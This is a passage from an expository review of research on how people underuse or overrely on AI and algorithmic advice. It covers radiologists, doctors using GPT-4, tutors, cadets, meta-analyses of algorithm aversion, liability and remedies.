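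Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI provides separate evidence that is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The odds should rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise the probability to only about 32 percent.

Radiologists who give the AI too little weight waste some of its information, but this alone cannot make them less accurate than they would be without it, because they still adjust their judgments in the right direction. Yet the radiologists did become less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The researchers traced this to a second error, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

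For example, suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50 percent chance that the patient has it. The AI, which has already accounted for the shadow and everything else the radiologist noticed, predicts 30 percent. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate to 30 percent. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will think the condition is even more likely. With the estimated weights, this radiologist would go up to about 59 percent.

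The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the AI should have changed them. The table shows how the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the experts' answers changed when the radiologists saw the AI's predictions.

| Correct adjustment, compared with the one for independent evidence | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
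| Same direction, smaller | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The AI helped considerably in about a quarter of assessments and did a little harm in the rest. Weighted by their share of assessments, these effects almost exactly cancel out.

Only underweighting the AI's prediction is disuse. Counting the same evidence twice is unskilled use, and urging radiologists to trust the AI more could make that error worse. If the radiologist who saw the shadow gave the AI full weight but still treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, their estimate would rise to 79 percent instead of 59. To avoid this, they would need to learn what the AI had already taken into account.

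The errors also look like mistakes of judgement rather than intent errors. The radiologists reported what they believed, and those beliefs were already too close to their own first readings.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that hospitals would usually do better to divide cases between AI and radiologists than to have radiologists read them with the AI's help. The AI would decide the cases where it was confident, and radiologists would read many of the uncertain ones without seeing its prediction. If missing a condition were serious enough, radiologists would take part in about half the cases. In an editorial published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, also argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists.

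The case for this division depends on radiologists continuing to make the same errors. The participants could not learn from the correct answers as they went along, and 48 percent of them improved with the AI. The researchers calculated that far more patients would benefit from having a radiologist and the AI work together if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

### Doctors with GPT-4

There are more ways to use a chatbot badly, because what it offers depends on what people ask. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence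 for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

Doctors without GPT-4 had a median score of 74 percent and doctors with it had a median score of 76 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent when the researchers gave it the cases with a carefully written prompt.

The doctors wrote their own questions for the chatbot, so they did not all receive the answers that scored 92 percent. A third of them had used such a chatbot at most once. The result therefore doesn't show that they rejected a machine that was much better than they were. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Doctors may have asked poor questions, dismissed correct suggestions or stuck to their first ideas.

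The scoring may also have contributed. The final diagnosis was worth at most two of 19 points, and many of the others were for listing the right evidence. A doctor who agreed with the model completely but was short of time could have lost points by copying down only some of its reasons.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, repeated the task with 70 other doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Doctors pasted in the whole case and the model produced an assessment, so they didn't need to write a good question. Some doctors saw this assessment before answering. Others answered first. The model then compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences, and the doctors could revise their answers.

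| Trial and method | Doctors without AI | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: doctors wrote their own questions | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: doctors answered first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues: GPT-4 answered first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

(The 2024 figures are medians and the 2025 figures are averages. The 2025 paper's summary gives 90 percent for GPT-4 alone, while its detailed results give 87.)

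In the 2025 trial, doctors closed more than half the gap between their performance and the model's when they answered first, and most of the gap when the model answered first. If the main problem in 2024 had been doctors refusing good advice, making the advice easier to obtain should have helped much less. So doctors' lack of skill in using the model probably explains a large part of the 2024 result. The comparison is not conclusive, because the second trial used different doctors a year later, and a member of the research team showed them how to use the system.

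The doctors who answered first were like the students who judged each slide before seeing the detector's answer. They often changed their answers after seeing the model's assessment, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 147 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Doctors who saw the model's assessment first still scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these parts. Attachment to a first answer could explain that difference, but Everett and colleagues also found signs that what the doctors had written influenced the model's supposedly independent assessment. Some doctors may therefore have received worse advice because they answered first.

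### Trials with newer systems

More recent studies mostly find that doctors improve when they receive an AI's suggestions directly. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, reviewed suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and diagnosed the same cases again. Average accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent among mid-career doctors and from 59 to 83 percent among senior ones. Some of the gain may come from seeing each case twice, but doctors who habitually rejected the AI's suggestions could not have improved so much.

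*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that changing the format of a model's radiology advice had a large effect. Advice in the standard format raised doctors' accuracy by 5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

Few of these studies report what happened when a doctor and the AI disagreed, which is the best place to look for disuse. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports these cases. Clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw an AI's recommendation and gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these cases, and it was right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33.

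These clinicians had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. It was wrong in 4 percent of the recommendations they accepted and in at least 32 percent of those they rejected. But a recommendation that is more doubtful than usual can still be more likely to be right than the clinician's own diagnosis. Accepting every recommendation would have lost the 33 correct rejections and gained the cases among the other 71 where the AI was right. If there were more than 33 such cases, the clinicians rejected the AI too often. The published totals don't show how many there were, because there were several possible diagnoses and the clinician and the AI could both be wrong.

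Otology professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66 percent of disagreements, compared with 84 percent for senior residents. The professors were right in 42 percent of their 26 rejections, and the senior residents in 47 percent of their 30. These samples are too small to show which group judged better, but the professors were more willing to overrule the AI and had no obvious advantage when they did.

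Expertise had a similar effect among tutors. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for students were effective. Without help, the tutors were right 70 percent of the time and the others 71 percent. When both groups saw verdicts from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, the tutors still scored 70 percent while the others rose to 74. The tutors overrode more of the AI's correct verdicts, but they also accepted fewer of its wrong ones. Like the baseball fans who neglected a simple rule, the tutors trusted their knowledge more than their results justified.

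### Combinations of people and AI across 74 studies

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combinations did worse on average, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

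People can show that shortfall even when the AI has made them more accurate. A person who is right 70 percent of the time alone and 80 percent with an AI, but would be right 85 percent of the time by copying it, has gained ten points and still falls short. The shortfall still means that people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own overruled it and did worse than if they had accepted it, as in some of the earlier experiments with automated aids.

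In about three quarters of the experimental conditions, the AI gave people one specific answer, so difficulty in asking the right question cannot explain most of the shortfall. People may still have lacked the experience to know when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies and found that the typical one gave participants no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. The median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies told people the correct answers as they went along.

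The reanalysis divided the studies by whether participants received this feedback and whether the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.31 standard deviations (plausible range 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by about 0.30, though the plausible range was from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only when people can check them against outcomes. A person who learns that the AI's reasons are sound for one kind of case and weak for another can adjust how much to rely on it.

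This idea is reasonable but still needs a direct test. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The studies that offered both feedback and explanations came from only five publications. The reanalysis found no evidence that feedback helped without explanations. This is consistent with the prospective-juror experiments, where telling people the outcome of each case did not lead them to use a better equation.

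If the idea is right, some disuse is a sign of inexperience. But more time at work may not reduce it. A hiring manager who never hears how long recruits stayed can overrule predictions for years without learning whether doing so was wise, and a radiologist may never find out whether a patient had the condition.

### Liability and responsibility to patients

Doctors may overrule an AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most of whom said that responsibility for a decision stays with the doctor. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." A doctor who may have to justify a decision to a patient or a court has good reason to want one they can explain.

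Whether legal liability leads doctors to rely on their own judgement can depend on how much of the loss they bear. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a doctor who can either confirm an AI's recommendation quickly or make an independent diagnosis with more effort. In the main example, the extra effort costs the doctor the equivalent of $60, and an error causes a loss of $2,000. The doctor is right 95 percent of the time when diagnosing independently and 90 percent when confirming the AI's recommendation. Independent diagnosis therefore reduces the average loss by $100, and the doctor will choose it if liable for more than 60 percent of losses.

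That result depends on the doctor being more accurate than the AI. If the AI is more accurate, confirming its recommendation both saves effort and avoids errors, so greater liability gives the doctor another reason to follow it.

Liability can favour overruling a better AI only if doctors are blamed more for some errors than for others. Suppose that, over 100 patients, a doctor would make 15 diagnostic errors by relying on their own judgement and 10 by following the AI. If courts or employers punish an error made by following the AI more than one and a half times as severely as an error of the doctor's own, the doctor can expect less punishment by relying on their own judgement. Doing so serves the doctor's interests, but five more patients are misdiagnosed. Courts and employers would have to change how they assign blame to remedy this.

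The radiology experiment suggests that disuse can occur without liability. The patients were past cases, so no error could harm anyone or lead to a lawsuit, yet the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of missing something made radiologists unwilling to lower their estimates. Radiologists who never lowered them would always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, but on average those in the experiment lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Habits formed under the threat of lawsuits could still have influenced them in other ways.

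A duty to patients is a weaker defence of overruling an AI, because patients benefit from accurate diagnoses whoever makes them. But that duty can justify checking the AI, since an AI that is accurate in trials may fail on a different group of patients. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

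That risk has to be large to justify ignoring the AI altogether. Suppose an AI is normally right 90 percent of the time but only 50 percent when it has a fault, while a doctor is right 80 percent of the time. If the doctor can't tell whether the AI is faulty, they should follow it unless the chance of a fault is above one in four. Monitoring the AI's results could detect a fault without requiring every doctor to second-guess every prediction.

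Doctors may also be poor at detecting such faults. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave the treatment and saw results that should have revealed the error, but they struggled to learn from them. A hospital that lets doctors overrule an AI to protect patients from its failures therefore needs to record what happens when they do, so it can tell whether they are correcting errors or adding them.

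## How common the preference for oneself over the machine is

The students, managers and doctors described so far often gave machines too little weight, but people do not always prefer human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. This preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement, and experts gave little weight to advice from either source.

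### Weight on advice

Logg and colleagues asked participants to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them estimate again. They measured how far the advice moved people:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man weighs 180 pounds, sees an estimate of 160 and settles on 174. They have moved 6 of the possible 20 pounds, so their weight on the advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if they ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it. People whose adviser is about as accurate as they are should usually move halfway to the advice, but earlier research found that they typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way.

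In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and he actually weighed 164. This figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to past participants or to an algorithm that had run calculations on their guesses. People gave it an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. With those weights, someone whose first guess was 20 pounds too high would end up about 11 pounds too high in the first case and 14 in the second. (Individuals varied widely around these averages, so some probably ignored the advice and others adopted it completely.)

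People also gave an algorithm's advice more weight than other people's in tasks that seem less suited to calculation. When they predicted how songs would rank on a popularity chart, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's 0.21. When they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one person would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

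People can give an algorithm more weight than they give another person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large on average, a participant should give the single adviser a weight of one half and the average of 314 estimates a weight of 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24, which was 0.26 too low, and the algorithm a weight of 0.34, which was 0.66 too low.

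### When the alternative is oneself

Logg and colleagues also used the airline forecasting task from the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. They had 403 people choose whose forecast would determine a bonus of up to $1. Participants chose before making any forecast and without seeing anyone's past results. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm over another participant, while 66 percent chose it over themselves.

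The share of participants who rejected the algorithm rose from 12 percent when the alternative was another participant to 34 percent when it was themselves. Both groups were offered the same algorithm, so a dislike of algorithms cannot explain the increase. Overconfidence may explain some of it. Participants were more confident in the algorithm than in themselves or another participant, but the gap in confidence was about a third smaller for themselves than for the other participant.

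Even so, two thirds of those who could have bet on themselves chose the algorithm, whereas most of the students in the soldier experiments kept their own answers. Logg and colleagues' participants had not yet done the task or seen the algorithm make a mistake, so they had no answers of their own to defend and no errors to hold against it. In the first of the 2015 forecasting experiments, most people who had not seen the model's forecasts also chose the model. People therefore seem to develop a strong preference for their own answers as they do the task or watch the machine, rather than starting with one.

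Experts may start out preferring their own judgment to an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Everyone guessed a man's weight and estimated the chances of three events, including Britain formally notifying the European Union that it would leave. The online participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, but the professionals relied little on either. The professionals seem to have trusted themselves too much, rather than distrusting algorithms in particular.

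Logg and colleagues concluded that resisting advice made the professionals less accurate, since they forecast less accurately than the online participants when both groups had an algorithm's advice. The evidence for this loss of accuracy is weaker than the evidence that the professionals resisted advice. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result for both possible outcomes and adding the two squares, so lower scores are better. The advice scored 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55 on the three questions, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.50. The advice did badly because it gave only a 12 percent chance to an event that happened in the last days of the year. With only three questions, one such surprise can determine how much ignoring advice appears to reduce accuracy.

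### Machines compared with other people

Two meta-analyses from 2025 pool hundreds of results on how people respond to AI and to humans. Both use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Here a positive value means people favoured the AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means that the average rating given to the AI is higher than about 61 percent of those given to the human.

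*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The average effect was 0.27 (plausible range 0.17 to 0.37) when both conditions held and −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) otherwise. The supplement gives separate results for each combination of perceived capability and need for personal treatment, excluding eight outlying effects.

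| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average *d* | Range expected to hold 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People still preferred a human to a capable AI when they wanted personal treatment. The ranges are also wide enough that a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans, even under the conditions most favourable to AI.

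The soldier experiments belong in the first row. Students expected a machine to make far fewer errors than a person, and spotting camouflage doesn't require personal treatment, so they should have preferred the machine to a human aid. In the 2002 experiments, which the meta-analysis includes, students did report attitudes that favoured the machine, but they disused it more than the human aid. The pooled results show a milder split, with appreciation stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

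*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI of −0.21. The aversion shrank from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 on. Emotional responses changed most, from −0.60 to −0.17. Judgements of AI's performance and competence rose from −0.31 to almost zero, while behavioural responses moved less, from −0.32 to −0.19. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies.

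These averages bear only partly on disuse. Only 67 of the 440 effects measured actual behaviour, and in 388 the participants had no real stake in their answers. The human alternative was usually an expert. Aversion to the AI averaged −0.27 when it was compared with an expert and was absent when it was compared with a non-expert. Someone who would rather hear from a doctor than from a program of unknown quality may be choosing sensibly. The AI was clearly the better performer in only 35 effects, and their average of −0.11 could have been due to chance.

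Above all, most of these studies asked people to choose between a machine and somebody else. They can show whether people favour humans over machines, but not how strongly people favour themselves over both. In the airline task, people strongly preferred the algorithm to a stranger, yet a third of those who could rely on themselves did so. Average aversion can therefore be near zero even when there is a good deal of disuse.

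### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people's willingness to abandon their own answers in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the source of the news report that West Point cadets' trust in AI matched its quality better than the public's did. The cadets took part in 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

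Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice trials with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, each within seven or ten seconds and with parts of the image obscured. On most trials they then received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was correct. They also told participants that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

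Kahn and colleagues looked at the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against the guide. They defined automation bias as switching to a wrong recommendation and algorithm aversion as rejecting a correct one.

| Outcome, as a share of trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |

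By these figures, the two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, and much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not made them more willing to follow good advice.

But the first row almost certainly overstates rejection, because it seems to treat cadets as rejecting correct advice when they identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four of the study's nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The researchers based the cadets' percentages on 516 trials, nearly all of them. Counting only trials on which the AI contradicted the cadet would have left about half as many.

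The AI was right about half the time. A participant who guessed at random would have disagreed with correct advice on only a quarter of all trials, so genuine rejections could not have reached 44 percent. If the cadets did as well as in practice, when they were right 77 percent of the time, genuine rejections made up at most about 12 percent of trials. They may still have been more common than accepting wrong advice, but the published totals do not show that. The similarity between the groups is not very informative either, because both groups seldom switched, and so both figures had to fall just below 50 percent, the share of trials on which the advice was correct.

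Participants who rejected this AI were also not disusing it in the sense of giving up a better expected result. A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time would do worse by always following an adviser that is right half the time. Participants did not know how poor the adviser was, and some had heard that it was well tested, so their choices are still some evidence of how much they trusted it.

The comparison between AI and human advisers is more informative about general algorithm aversion. Cadets changed their answers on 6.5 percent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice. The public did so on 12.1 and 11.1 percent, so neither group followed the AI less often than a human. Cadets responded more to whether the adviser was well tested, changing their answers on 8.5 percent of trials when it was and 4.6 percent when it was not.

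Cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for practice accuracy, age, sex and background in AI. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and the public's practice accuracy was only 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, so they had little reason to defend their own answers.

### Automation bias and the choice of denominator

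Other evidence suggests that people rely on machines too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites examples of automation bias from aviation, medical diagnosis and everyday chatbot use. In one example, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

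These findings can coexist with widespread disuse, partly because researchers divide the errors by different totals. Suppose a person is right in 70 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a machine in 90 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 340 cases, with the machine right in 270 and the person right in 70. If the person accepts the machine's answer in 80 percent of each group, they will reject correct advice in 54 of the 270 cases and accept wrong advice in 56 of the 70.

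| Errors as a share of | Rejected correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Cases with that kind of advice | 6% | 56% |
| Disagreements with that kind of advice | 20% | 80% |

The two errors look equally common in the first row, while the other rows make the person look far too trusting. Yet this person would do better by relying on the machine more, since they get 86 percent correct and always following it would get 90 percent.

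The last row corresponds to a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) attributes to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure counts correct first judgements that people overturn because of wrong advice. It is useful for detecting harm from bad advice, but to tell whether someone relies on a machine too much overall, a researcher also has to count the errors that the machine helped them avoid.

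Kahn and colleagues' results also depend on the denominator. Using a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that the public accepted that advice 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. These rates are about twice those in the earlier table because only about half the advice was wrong.

The mix of good and bad advice also affects which attitude to AI appears right. In *Bias in the Loop*, which the safety report cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and four of the seven used to measure performance were wrong. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures.

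Scepticism should help when most suggestions are wrong and hurt when few are. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75 percent of wrong suggestions and 30 percent of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 65 percent and 20 percent. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 73 percent of suggestions correctly and the enthusiast 71 percent. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic falls to about 71 percent and the enthusiast rises to about 79 percent.

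Some acceptance of wrong suggestions has little to do with trust. Participants in the emissions study caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Many presumably accepted the harder errors because they could not recognise them. People also accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one took more effort because they had to supply the right figure, but they rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, and a fuller statistical analysis found no clear difference.

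Beck, Eckman and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which made no meaningful difference to how people treated the later ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it err, which may be because the forecasters saw the true results beside the model's forecasts, whereas participants in this study had to find the errors themselves and may have missed some.

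Automation bias may also be weaker among people who know and care about the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. All four studies that showed no evidence of it involved experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Online workers who are paid by the task save time by accepting whatever the machine suggests. Professionals are more likely to check, and the national security experts' disregard for advice suggests that professionals can also trust advice too little.

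### Which remedies work best

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If half of a group would otherwise use an algorithm, and their willingness to use it follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 59 percent.

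The researchers divided the remedies into those that change the person, the algorithm or the context in which the two interact. Changes to the context worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, enough to raise use from 50 to about 71 percent in the same example. These changes include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

Some of the remedies in earlier experiments look stronger by this measure. In the 2007 soldier experiment, performance feedback reduced disuse from 84 to 55 percent before any scenario training, an effect of about 0.87. Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles raised its use from 47 to 71 percent, an effect of about 0.63. Single experiments often produce larger effects than the average of many, so feedback or adjustment might not beat a change of context in a direct comparison.

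Showing people how many errors they and the machine have made favours the machine only when it has made fewer, so this remedy can steer people away from a bad machine as well as towards a good one. Telling people that many others found an algorithm useful could make them trust it whether or not it is better than they are. Before using that second remedy, an employer would need to know that the algorithm outperforms the particular people who will rely on it.
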